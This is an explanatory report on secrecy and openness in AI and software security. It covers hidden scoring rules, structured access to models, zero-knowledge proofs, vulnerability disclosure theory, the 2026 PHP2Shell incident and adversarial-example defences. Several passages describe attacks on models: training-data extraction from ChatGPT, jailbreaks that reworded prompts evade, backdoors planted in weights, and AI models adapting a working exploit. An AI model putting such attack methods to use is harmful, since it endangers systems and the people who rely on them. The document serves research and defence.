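Organisations also use secrecy to stop people from gaming their decisions. Governments and companies have defended secret methods for choosing which taxpayers to audit, preventing terrorism, measuring credit risk and pricing life insurance, according to NYU Law's *Inner Workings*. The argument is strongest where a rule depends on something people can easily change. If a tax office announced that it audits only deductions above $10,000, many dishonest taxpayers would claim $9,900 and avoid an audit.

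Cofone and Strandburg (2019) examine this argument in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* and conclude that people can game decisions in only a narrow range of situations, even when the organisation discloses a lot. They consider how closely the measured factor tracks what the organisation wants to know, how easily people can change that factor, and whether such changes lead to wrong decisions.

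The case for secrecy differs across the city's three criteria. Applicants can win money for a worse project by inflating the count of residents, so there is a case for hiding exactly how the model scores that count. They cannot change their record of finished projects by rewriting a form, if the city checks the record. Publishing the budget criterion may lead applicants to write more realistic budgets, which is what the city wants. The city could therefore publish much of its scoring without inviting serious gaming, and withhold only the part that applicants can fake.

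The case for secrecy is stronger for the questions used to test AI models. A test covers a small sample of the tasks a model might face, so the score is useful only if the model does about as well on the rest. A developer who has the questions can train the model on them and raise its score without making it more capable. This can also happen by accident, since training data comes from the internet, where people post test material. Gokaslan and colleagues removed Wikipedia from their dataset because several tests drew on it.

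Secret test questions also fit Kerckhoffs's principle better than most secrets in AI. A tester can publish what the test covers and how it is scored, keep only the questions private, and replace them if they leak. However, outsiders cannot check the questions for errors or bias, so they have to trust the tester.

### When a hidden rule hurts the organisation that hides it

Secrecy can make decisions less accurate even when it prevents some gaming. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines organisations that make a rule stricter because they expect people to game it, but also keep the rule secret. People then try to guess the rule from what happened to others. In Germany, for example, volunteers pooled their data to work out the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

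Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone with a true score of 50 or more, and applicants can inflate their scores by up to 10 points. The bank sets the pass mark at 60. If it publishes the mark, everyone with a true score of 50 or more can reach it and nobody below 50 can, so every decision is correct.

Suppose the bank now hides its mark of 60, and applicants guess that it is 57. Those with true scores between 50 and 57 raise their scores only to 57, and those between 57 and 60 do nothing because they think they have already passed. The bank rejects all of them although they all qualify, so a guess 3 points too low leads to wrong rejections across a 10-point range. If applicants instead guess 63, those between 50 and 53 think the mark is out of reach and don't try, so the bank wrongly rejects them too.

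Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the bank's error rate with a hidden rule minus its error rate with the same rule published:

price of opacity = err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

Here *f* is the bank's rule and *f̂* is the applicants' guess at it. The first term is the error rate when applicants respond to their guess, and the second is the rate when they respond to the real rule. If the price is positive, the bank would do better to publish its rule.

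How hiding the rule affects the bank's accuracy depends on the people whose result changes. Ghalme and colleagues prove that, in their model, all of these people would pass under a published rule and fail under a hidden one. Hiding the rule therefore adds an error for each of them who is qualified and corrects one for each who is not. The corrections cannot outnumber the errors that the published rule would have made, so the bank must become less accurate whenever the share of people whose result changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate. If that error rate is 5%, for example, accuracy must fall once the result changes for more than 10% of applicants.

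Researchers tested the effect of hiding a lending rule using 20,222 loan requests from the lending website Prosper. When simulated applicants could learn from only a few other people's results, hiding the rule reduced accuracy by about 9 percentage points. Even with 4,096 examples each, accuracy was about 4 points lower. With few examples, roughly half of the qualified applicants were rejected when they would have been approved under a published rule. Applicants with few social connections fared worst because they had fewer results to learn from. In one case from the site's social network, a woman would have been approved if she had left her details unchanged, but nearly all her contacts had been rejected. She guessed the rule wrongly, changed her details and was rejected too.

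The results come from a simulation of how people would respond, and the bank's "correct" answers were Prosper's own credit grades rather than records of who repaid. Hiding a rule can also improve accuracy, as it did in an artificial population that Ghalme and colleagues built, where the applicants' mistakes happened to correct the bank's. They also show that a bank can learn a good rule while keeping it secret if it knows how applicants will guess the rule, but they consider this unrealistic.

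A bank that could keep its rule perfectly secret would not need to toughen it. On the Prosper data, an ordinary rule applied to people who changed nothing was about as accurate as a tougher rule that was fully published. Partial secrecy gave lower accuracy than either, and organisations usually end up with it when the people they judge can compare results.

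## The case for controlled access

Supporters of controlled access think developers have an option between publishing a model and hiding it, because people can use a model without possessing it. The usual name for this approach, structured access, comes from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). The developer keeps the model and lets others use it remotely, under conditions meant to prevent them from doing harm with it or escaping the limits by altering or copying it.

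### Using a model without having it

A trained model is a file that people can read and copy, but it is also a tool. Debates about publication are usually about which information to withhold. Shevlane thinks withholding works well for facts such as medical records, where an owner can share some and keep others private, but badly for know-how. People need a certain amount of information to run a model at all, and once they have it, they can run it for any purpose. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem when they published DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text, without the last piece of code needed to generate words. The chatbot produced nothing without that code, but users who found a substitute online could run it in full.

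A developer that hosts the model has finer control over its use. OpenAI considered some uses of GPT-3 safe, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It could watch for violations, block the customers responsible and change the rules later. Such rules can also replace difficult engineering. A developer that does not want its model to diagnose illnesses can turn away customers who plan to use it that way, instead of removing medical text from the training data.

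Developers often learn about harm late, so being able to withdraw a model is valuable. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are apparent, they are already irreversible. The developer of a hosted model can still restrict or end access after seeing its effects.

By this definition, the staged release of GPT-2 was not structured access. The smaller versions were worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones, and anyone who downloaded one could alter it.

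Some products, such as driverless cars, cannot depend on a remote server because they may lose their internet connection. Researchers have tried to protect models that run on the user's own hardware, for instance by training a model to work well only with a secret key, or by making it so sensitive that any retraining ruins it. Shevlane calls this an uphill struggle, because the user controls the computer and the developer cannot see what happens on it.

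### Degrees of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, places the options on a scale with six levels.

| Level | What outsiders get |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement |
| Staged | More of the system over time |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own website or app |
| Interface for programmers (API) | Automated queries from their own software, sometimes with extras such as retraining |
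| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other part, such as the training data |
| Fully open | Every part, including data and code |

The more open a system is, the more easily outsiders can audit and study it, but the harder it is for the developer to control misuse. At most levels of openness, the developer must also decide whether to admit everyone or only approved users. Approval works poorly for downloads because approved researchers can pass the file to colleagues who were not approved. Staged release doesn't fit neatly on the scale because it is a schedule that can lead to any of the more open levels.

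Solaiman later concluded that the scale leaves out an important factor, whether people can actually use a model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calls this accessibility and distinguishes it from availability. Accessibility depends on money, hardware, the technical skill required, and whether the model does what people need, such as working in their language. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running even a compressed version took at least $200,000 worth of processors. Anyone with a browser could use GPT-4, even though its weights were secret.

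Easy access also helps people who intend harm. In the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) cited the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump building that January after using ChatGPT to help plan the attack. An easily accessible model with secret weights can therefore reach many more dangerous people than one with public weights, so supporters of controlled access want to control use of the model as well as possession of its weights.

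### The mechanisms and their threats

Offering a model through an interface mainly protects against theft and misuse. If the city's supplier keeps the weights on its own computers, a customer cannot remove the safeguards. The supplier can also limit queries, which slows anyone trying to distil the model. A similar limit on form submissions slows an applicant testing hundreds of wordings against the filter. Neither limit affects the official who edits the system prompt, because the official has permission to do so.

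Identity checks address misuse that a filter cannot recognise from the text alone. A request to analyse malicious code looks much the same from a hospital's security team as from a criminal. A provider that checks who its customers are can give vetted defenders a model that refuses less and everyone else the standard one. Laboratories that make DNA to order already screen requests for a similar reason. Identity checks fail if an approved user shares a password or passes on the model's answers.

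Staged release addresses misuse that nobody has foreseen. A provider can start with a few vetted users, study what they do, and then admit more. If the provider hosts the model, it can also return to an earlier stage.

Research access to a model's inner workings helps outsiders find flaws and hidden manipulation, such as a backdoor that one of the supplier's engineers has trained into the weights. Researchers do not need a copy of the weights for this. Shevlane suggests that they send the developer a program that analyses the model, and the developer runs it and returns the results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides evaluators' access into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels. Grey-box access can include the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and white-box access includes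 permission to retrain the model.

Confidential disclosure to auditors addresses manipulation by the people who run a system, without helping anyone game it. The city could show its full system prompt only to an auditor. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, including document rooms on the company's premises, escorts, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of every file an auditor opens. The residents still have to trust the auditor and may see only a redacted report.

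### Proofs that keep the model secret

Cryptography could reduce the need for that trust. Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues brought this idea into the debate about automated decisions in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), arguing that publishing a program's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. An organisation could instead prove that it fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone, a property they called procedural regularity.

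The proof starts with a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. Before the deadline, the city takes its system prompt *m* and a long random number *r*, and puts both through a hash function, a public calculation that turns any data into a short string. It then publishes the result:

*c* = H(*m*, *r*)

Nobody can work backwards from *c* to the prompt, and the random number prevents people from confirming a guess at the wording. When the city reveals the prompt *m* and the random number *r*, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result is *c*. The city cannot swap in another prompt, because finding a different pair with the same result would take far more computing power than anyone has. It can commit to the model's weights in the same way.

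Opening the envelope would show the prompt to future applicants. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. She hides them behind her back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. You tell her whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million (1/2²⁰). After 20 correct answers, she is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

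Cryptographers can do something similar for a computer program by turning its calculation into a list of equations, which a checker can test without seeing the secret values in them. The city could prove to an applicant that the committed prompt and weights, applied to her form, produced her score. An official who changed the prompt after the deadline, or for a favoured applicant, could not produce a valid proof.

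An official who added the line *before* the city made its commitment would not be caught, because every score would correctly follow from the biased prompt. To catch this, the city would also have to prove something about the rule itself, such as that changing the district on a form never changes the score. Even that proof would miss a model that guesses the district from street names in the project description. Many safety claims are even harder to state mathematically. For example, nobody has an exact definition of a model that will not help criminals, so there is no precise claim to prove.

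The computation required is another obstacle. A model that uses all of its 10 billion weights for each word performs at least 10 billion multiplications per word, and the proof has to cover every one. Charnock and colleagues think zero-knowledge proofs will probably have to become more efficient and less burdensome before companies can rely on them at scale. They say the same of secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that can run an outsider's test on a secret model. For now, proofs suit a small scoring formula much better than a large language model.

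### What researchers need, and what providers offer

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to establish the minimum access outside researchers need. They reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers from companies, 26 studied only models to which the researchers had internal access, compared with one of the 18 papers from universities. Interfaces were adequate for some work, mostly tests of how models behave, but none of the 44 papers on interpretability or alignment (making models act as people intend) relied on an interface alone.

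Seven interviewees, all at universities, said that access often determined which projects they pursued. Missing information about a model can also spoil a finished project. One author attributed a model's odd behaviour to its training on human ratings, then learned from several sources that it had never been trained on them.

Bucknall and Trager recommend a special research interface with five additions to ordinary querying:

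- information about the model and how the developer trained it
- the probabilities behind its answers
- continued access to old versions, so that others can repeat an experiment
- the ability to retrain the model
- sets of models that differ in only one respect, such as size

They left out viewing or changing a model's internal calculations because they considered this too sensitive while the methods that need it were still immature. Their list is therefore fairly modest, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer all of it in 2026.

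According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed its self-service retraining to new customers on 7 May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Anthropic does not offer retraining through its own interface, although a preview exists on Amazon's cloud service, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026).

Developers have a mixed record of keeping old model versions available. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, and scheduled GPT-4 for shutdown in October 2026. Anthropic keeps some retired models available on request. Evidence on whether developers still provide answer probabilities is limited. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, users report that OpenAI's reasoning models do not provide them. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs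 support removed?*, a user reports that with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 still provided them, but requests to GPT-5.2 had begun to return errors a few days earlier.

Companies mostly offer researchers free use of ordinary models. Anthropic usually gives successful applicants $1,000 in credits for its standard models, and reserves unreleased ones for very few testing partners. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* sets the same amount as a maximum, also for publicly available models. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined ten access programmes for academics and found that six gave credits, two user accounts, one computing time and one a mixture. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) describes a much larger offer, but it is also for use of the product.

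Free use helps, since some of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees warned that university laboratories with tight budgets might become unable to afford enough queries for rigorous experiments. But it does not let anyone inspect a model's internals. Researchers without a special arrangement still need open-weight models for that, so the argument that controlled access can replace open weights in research depends more on the access providers could offer than on what they offer now.

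### The provider as judge

Advocates of openness object that controlled access lets a company decide who may examine its product. Anthropic, for example, may reject an application to its programme for any reason and does not explain individual rejections. Researchers who test its safeguards remain subject to its usage policy, though the company can exempt close collaborators of its staff and runs a separate reward scheme for people who find jailbreaks. A company could use such discretion to keep out its critics, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from ordinary selection.

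Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, support controlled access but describe companies' access decisions as often ad hoc, opaque and based on little evidence. OpenAI's safety framework at the time, for example, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties without defining who counted as trusted. Kembery and Reed want each company to publish its procedure and commit in advance to conditions for granting or revoking each type of access. Outsiders could then point out when a company broke its commitments, although the company would still write the rules.

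Shevlane would go further and take some decisions about access away from developers. Governments could require a minimum level of research access, or a neutral body could host models from many developers and decide who may do what with them. Bucknall and Trager similarly suggest that a board independent of the company's own research should rule on applications for access.

Shevlane also doubts that open release spreads power as widely as its supporters expect. People who download a model gain the freedom to use it as they like, but no say in how others use it. Many AI tools also help those who already have authority. If handcuffs became widely available, the police would still be the ones allowed to make arrests, and an employee cannot use workplace surveillance software to monitor the boss.

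This is a good reply to the claim that open weights make society more equal, but a weaker one to the city, which wants to keep running the model it has tested even if the supplier changes its terms. To do that, the city needs the freedom to run its own copy, which it lacks.

### How much access gives away

Companies and advocates of secrecy worry that access and disclosure create risks of their own. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US agency NTIA, counts security among the main risks of admitting outsiders. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators can use answer probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture. Evaluators who test a version that doesn't refuse requests could misuse it, and those who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Bucknall and Trager add that someone who can see enough of a model's internal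 calculations can approximately reconstruct its weights. Publishing a model's size may also encourage rivals to build one as large.

Supporters reply that companies can manage these risks by giving each researcher only the access the project requires, and reserving deeper access for people who have earned more trust. Charnock and colleagues think that the precautions used in other industries would probably suffice. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation, and calls for a shared set of access tiers. These replies are plausible but rest mainly on comparison with other fields. Anyone who obtains leaked weights has a working copy of the model, a risk with no equivalent when an inspector leaks a bank's documents.

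Companies might also reasonably offer outsiders more queries and a larger auditing program instead of deep access to a model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small auditing programs and varied their size, how many queries they could make and how much of a model they could see. When the task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, more queries and a larger program helped more than seeing inside the model.

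In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input instead of the real one, and the auditing program had to detect the switch. Access to the model's internal calculations was decisive. The experiment used small models built for the purpose, so the result may not carry over to large ones. If it does, extra queries are a poor substitute for internal access when the auditor has reason to distrust the company.

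## Who gains from a published flaw

Researchers who find a flaw in a system must decide whether to tell its owner, its other users or everyone. Hall and colleagues expect openness about flaws to help defenders, while Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help attackers more often in AI than in ordinary software. Two models from computer security show what determines whether attackers or defenders gain, and an emergency in October 2026 shows how the race between them can go.

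### Four kinds of disclosure

Computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, while people in the Second World War were warned that "loose lips sink ships". Peter Swire, an American law professor, argues in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) that each is right under different conditions. He sorts disclosures into four cases according to how much a disclosure helps attackers, by pointing out a weakness they would have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them.

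| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

An army that publishes the position of its minefield helps the enemy, and its own troops could have learned the position through orders. When a design is open source, outside experts improve it and attackers learn little they could not have found out anyway. Repeating information in the public domain changes little because it is already well known.

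Information sharing is the hardest case because it helps both defenders and attackers. If someone publishes an unfixed flaw in the city's filter, the supplier's other customers can take precautions, but applicants also learn which weakness to exploit.

Swire contrasts computers with minefields. A hidden minefield may stop the first soldiers who walk into it, but the next ones will go around. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers get few attempts and each one takes a lot of effort or risk. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) highlights the variable L in Swire's model, which is how much an attacker learns from each attempt. For most software, attempts take little effort or risk and L is high. Anyone with a copy of a program can attack it a thousand times at home, and Swire says much the same of firewalls and encryption algorithms. Secret surveillance is an exception, because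 people who do not know about a hidden camera learn nothing by walking past it.

The security researcher Dave Aitel objected to Swire's conclusion that computer security and physical security do not necessarily differ. Aitel (2004) argued that people notice when someone steals a chair but may not know when someone has hacked them. If they don't know, attackers can learn from every attempt while defenders learn nothing, which makes secrecy even less reliable.

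Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many independent users, its maker cannot warn the friendly ones without also informing attackers, and nobody can order all users to install a fix. A widely used open-weight model meets all three conditions, whereas an army meets none.

### Why openness might make no difference

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, showed in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under standard assumptions, making flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally.

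The proof comes from research on software reliability. Testers find the most obvious flaws first, so progress slows as they go on. Suppose they try inputs at random, and flaw *i* has a probability of e^(−*E*ᵢ*t*) of remaining hidden after *t* hours, where *E*ᵢ measures how easily it turns up. In a large program with many flaws, the chance *p* that the next hour of testing finds one is then roughly

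*p* ≈ *K*/*t*

where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the testing time halves the chance that an attacker succeeds in any given hour.

Now suppose the owner hides the source code, so that everyone takes λ times as long to find a flaw. The defenders' *t* hours are worth only *t*/λ, so they leave more flaws behind. But each hour of an attacker's work is also worth only 1/λ as much:

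*p* ≈ (1/λ) × *K*/(*t*/λ) = *K*/*t*

For example, if *K* is 1 and defenders test open code for 10,000 hours, an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a flaw in the next hour. If the code is closed and everyone works seven times more slowly, the defenders' 10,000 hours equal about 1,430 hours of testing open code. That alone would raise the attacker's chance to 1 in 1,430, but the attacker is also seven times slower, which brings it back to 1 in 10,000.

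If defenders can see the code and attackers can't, however, the attacker's chance falls to *K*/λ*t*, and secrecy works. Anderson thought this advantage would be brief for commercial software. A company might employ dozens of testers who can see the code, but tens of thousands of outsiders then test the finished product without seeing the code, and their work soon outweighs that of the company's testers. AI may weaken this argument, because a company can now run a large number of automated testers on code that outsiders never see.

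Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, noted that some readers had taken the theorem to mean that open systems are no better than closed ones in practice. The theorem applies to an ideal world, and is most useful for identifying what makes one kind of system better than the other in the real one.

Timing is one such factor. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, attackers can quickly check whether it works on open code, but need longer to test it on a closed product. Another factor is the owner's willingness to fix flaws. At one time, IBM fixed a flaw in its mainframe software only the eighth time someone reported it. Anderson's team gave one company nine months' notice of a flaw, and the company spent all nine months arguing about which department was to blame. Anderson concluded that owners may do little without the threat of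 eventual publication. Users may also do little, since each can leave the work of finding flaws to the others.

The number of rare flaws matters most. Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. An attacker needs only one, and will find any one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, so the chance that these include the attacker's is 0.1%.

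### Flaws that a patch cannot remove

Anderson's calculation assumes that defenders remove the flaws they find, which they can usually do in ordinary software with a patch. A language model has no faulty line of code to correct, so its developer can block the reported input or train the model to refuse it. Other wordings may still work, and the training may change how the model handles harmless requests.

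In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported to OpenAI that they could make ChatGPT reproduce passages from its training data, some of which contained personal details. They had recovered more than 10,000 examples for about $200. They gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing, and pointed out that blocking their prompt would not fix the underlying problem, that the model had memorised the text.

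An attack that works on one model may also work on other developers' models, but fixing the first model does not protect the others. Telling only the first developer about the flaw leaves the others exposed, while publishing it lets attackers try the method on all the models. In Swire's terms, publication may help attackers a lot and defenders only a little, at least until somebody finds a general remedy.

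Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose a shared system for reporting flaws in AI. Researchers would follow agreed rules when looking for flaws and report them on a standard form. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws, including harmful behaviour and conventional security holes, and promise not to punish researchers who follow the rules. A coordinating body would pass each report to every developer and user who might be affected. Today a researcher may have to work out which companies' systems share the flaw and contact each company separately.

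This would get warnings to defenders first, which would move model flaws closer to Swire's information-sharing case. It would not create a fix where none exists, and every additional recipient could leak the report.

Researchers also need protection to look for flaws. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, while a technical one is a promise not to close their accounts for testing the model. Anthropic's protection is partial, since researchers in its access programme generally remain bound by its usage policy. A researcher who might lose an account for sending a forbidden request has good reason not to look for flaws, or not to report them.

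### The PHP emergency

Coordinated disclosure had one of its largest tests in October 2026 with PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. The flaws could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in.

PHP's maintainers had seen the first signs of the problem in 2024, while following up an outside audit. They knew of no way to exploit it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks. The work stalled repeatedly for months. The PHP Foundation later blamed a structural failure in its decision-making and resources, according to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026). The foundation had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The known problem went unfixed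 largely because too few people had time for it, whereas Anderson had worried about companies that prefer to keep quiet.

That changed when the security company Calif found a way to exploit the flaw. The table combines several accounts of what followed, including the hour-by-hour timeline in Fastly's *PHP2Shell* and the dates of the private reports in @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026).

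| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the same underlying flaw to PHP in private |
| 24 August | Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reports another way to exploit it |
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy server records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers spread online, without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces the fix and moves its release from 22 to 21 October |
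| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The software supplier Chainguard publishes products that contain the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix to everyone |
| 24 October | Attackers run commands on a researcher's decoy servers |
| 26 October | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists both flaws as exploited |

The private stage lasted 71 days, within the 90 days that researchers customarily allow. That gave PHP time to write a fix and suppliers time to prepare their own versions. But a coordinated release requires telling more people as the date approaches, and each of them has to know the rules. The consultant whose post helped start the leak apologised and said nobody had told him about an embargo, according to *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* in Tom's Hardware.

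Chainguard's early release shows why fixes are sensitive. Attackers can work out a flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* describes an early fix as a map for attackers, and says a visible filter rule can give away the same information. Fastly had a commercial interest in the dispute, since it sells such filters and was criticising another provider that had deployed one early. Chainguard's chief executive defended the release, saying he had consulted other researchers and had made the fix available to everyone, including non-customers.

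The attempted attack on 17 October shows that secrecy may have failed even before the leak. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. The same article quotes the head of Cloudflare, which protects many websites, as saying that his company saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions.

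These numbers overstate the danger, partly because most attempts failed. Senders also claimed a defensive purpose, such as checking whether a server had the fix, in about a third of the traffic that Fastly recorded from tools named after the flaw. Attackers could lie about this, so the true share is uncertain.

### From attempts to break-ins

The attack on the decoy servers was the first solid evidence that outsiders could make the method work. Adel Karimi, who works on security at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 successful intrusions on three machines. He had configured them to make the attack easier, so his results proved that the attack was possible but not that it would work widely. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October another group's decoys had received more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses,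 but nobody had publicly confirmed a break-in at a real organisation.

The security company Dream found that attackers it believed to be Chinese had broken into 25 servers, some of which allegedly belonged to organisations affiliated with the US government. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) dates the start of the campaign to 23 October, two days after the fix. Another campaign, against Check Point security devices, had begun by 30 October and included tools for destroying data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

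Three weeks after the release, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* still reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Some specialists concluded that the industry had overreacted, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking in December whether it had. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia had all gone offline as a precaution.

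An experiment by the security company Hacktron suggests why so few attacks succeeded. *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* describes giving five AI models a working attack and asking them to adapt it to a different, isolated website. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The three open-weight models failed, one of them after more than 20 hours. This was one test on one target, but it fits Shevlane and Dafoe's idea that publication matters most to attackers who can apply a discovery but could not have made it themselves. In this test, a complete working attack would not have been enough for someone with no expertise and only the open-weight models.

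In *PHP vulnerabilities*, Lee calls the episode a victory for defenders because criminals could have done far more damage if they had found the flaws first. This is plausible, since Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all found routes to the same weakness within six weeks, and others with similar tools might well have found it too. However, Calif's researcher used an OpenAI model, so the discoveries may not have been fully independent.

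Whether defenders won also depends on how many installed the fix. The newspaper Nikkei reported that 48% of PHP sites had not installed it after three days, according to 吉政's *PHPの脆弱性対応の舞台裏、今後選ばれる技術の条件とは* (2026). On 19 November, more than half of some 50 million exposed servers still lacked it, according to data from the monitoring company Censys in Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026). Both figures show that publishing a fix protects only part of the public, but they count different things, so they do not show a trend. Some PHP installations may never receive the fix because they are inside devices that nobody maintains.

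### When AI finds flaws in bulk

PHP2Shell was one case among thousands. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 50 organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than finding them. The announcement doesn't include how many were fixed, so it shows how much work defenders have gained but leaves unclear how much safer they are.

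A fixed repair deadline is harder to defend under these conditions. Ninety days may be generous for a single report, but if 500 arrive together, that deadline may force the maintainer to publish some flaws without a fix or rush out faulty fixes. PHP's team also had to deal with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, and on 19 November it released fixes for another 18 flaws. A longer deadline is also risky, because attackers with similar AI models may find the same flaws during the wait. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

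Anderson's imaginary program with a million rare flaws shows what bulk discovery could change. If AI let defenders test it for a billion hours instead of a million, they would find about 632,000 of the flaws. Fixing them all would raise the time an attacker needs to find another from 1,000 hours to about 2,700, a small gain for so much repair work. But if defenders tested for ten billion hours and fixed everything they found, only about 45 flaws would remain, and an attacker would need more than 20 million hours to find one.

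On these assumptions, defenders gain little from finding most of the flaws but a great deal from finding nearly all of them. AI also makes attackers faster, so the result depends on whether defenders can search first and repair what they find. If they repair only a tenth of the flaws, they lose most of the benefit, however good their AI is at searching. Publishing details of the unrepaired flaws would then help attackers more than defenders.

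### Measuring the race

Better data could show whether a disclosure helps attackers or defenders. For each flaw, researchers would need the dates of the first private report, the fix, the first attempted attack and the first successful one, along with the share of users who had installed the fix by each day. They could then compare time to exploit with time to patch. For PHP2Shell, the first confirmed successful attack on a decoy came three days after the fix, when, by Nikkei's count, about half of sites were still exposed.

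Even complete dates would not show what would have happened without publication. Researchers could estimate this by measuring how often, and how soon, separate teams find the same flaw. If independent rediscovery is common and fast, keeping a flaw secret gains little time, and early disclosure looks better. Researchers could also compare similar flaws that owners fixed quietly with those they announced widely, to see whether publicity speeds up patching more than it speeds up attacks. Undetected break-ins would bias any such comparison, as Aitel's objection implies.

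For flaws in AI models, the equivalent measurements are how long a reported jailbreak keeps working, how many other models it works on, and how often a small change in wording defeats the fix. A shared reporting system like the one Longpre and colleagues propose could collect these figures as a by-product. If most fixes hold and spread to other developers, coordinated disclosure should work about as well for AI as it does for ordinary software. If small changes in wording usually defeat the fixes, delaying publication by 90 days mainly postpones the attack, and developers would do better to use the time to limit what a compromised model can do.

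## Does hiding a defence make it stronger?

A developer who cannot remove a flaw may try to keep the defence around it secret. Secrecy may be the only protection, in which case the defence fails once attackers learn how it works. It may slow attackers somewhat when the defence would work reasonably well even if it were public. Or it may hide the defence's weakness from the developer, who then trusts the defence too much. In experiments on image classifiers and language models, the effect of secrecy differs across these three cases.

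### Image defences that misled their designers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. Changes too small for a person to notice can, for instance, make a model label a photo of a dog as a cat. Attackers usually find such changes by using the gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if each pixel were slightly different.

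Around 2018, several new defences seemed to stop even attackers with white-box access. Such attackers typically use the model's gradient to work out which small changes to an image will make the model misclassify it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that most of the defences had only made the gradient useless for this purpose. Some included steps that have no gradient. Others added randomness, so that each calculation gave a different answer, or ran such long chains of calculation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. The defended models still misclassified slightly altered images, but the standard tools could no longer find those images.

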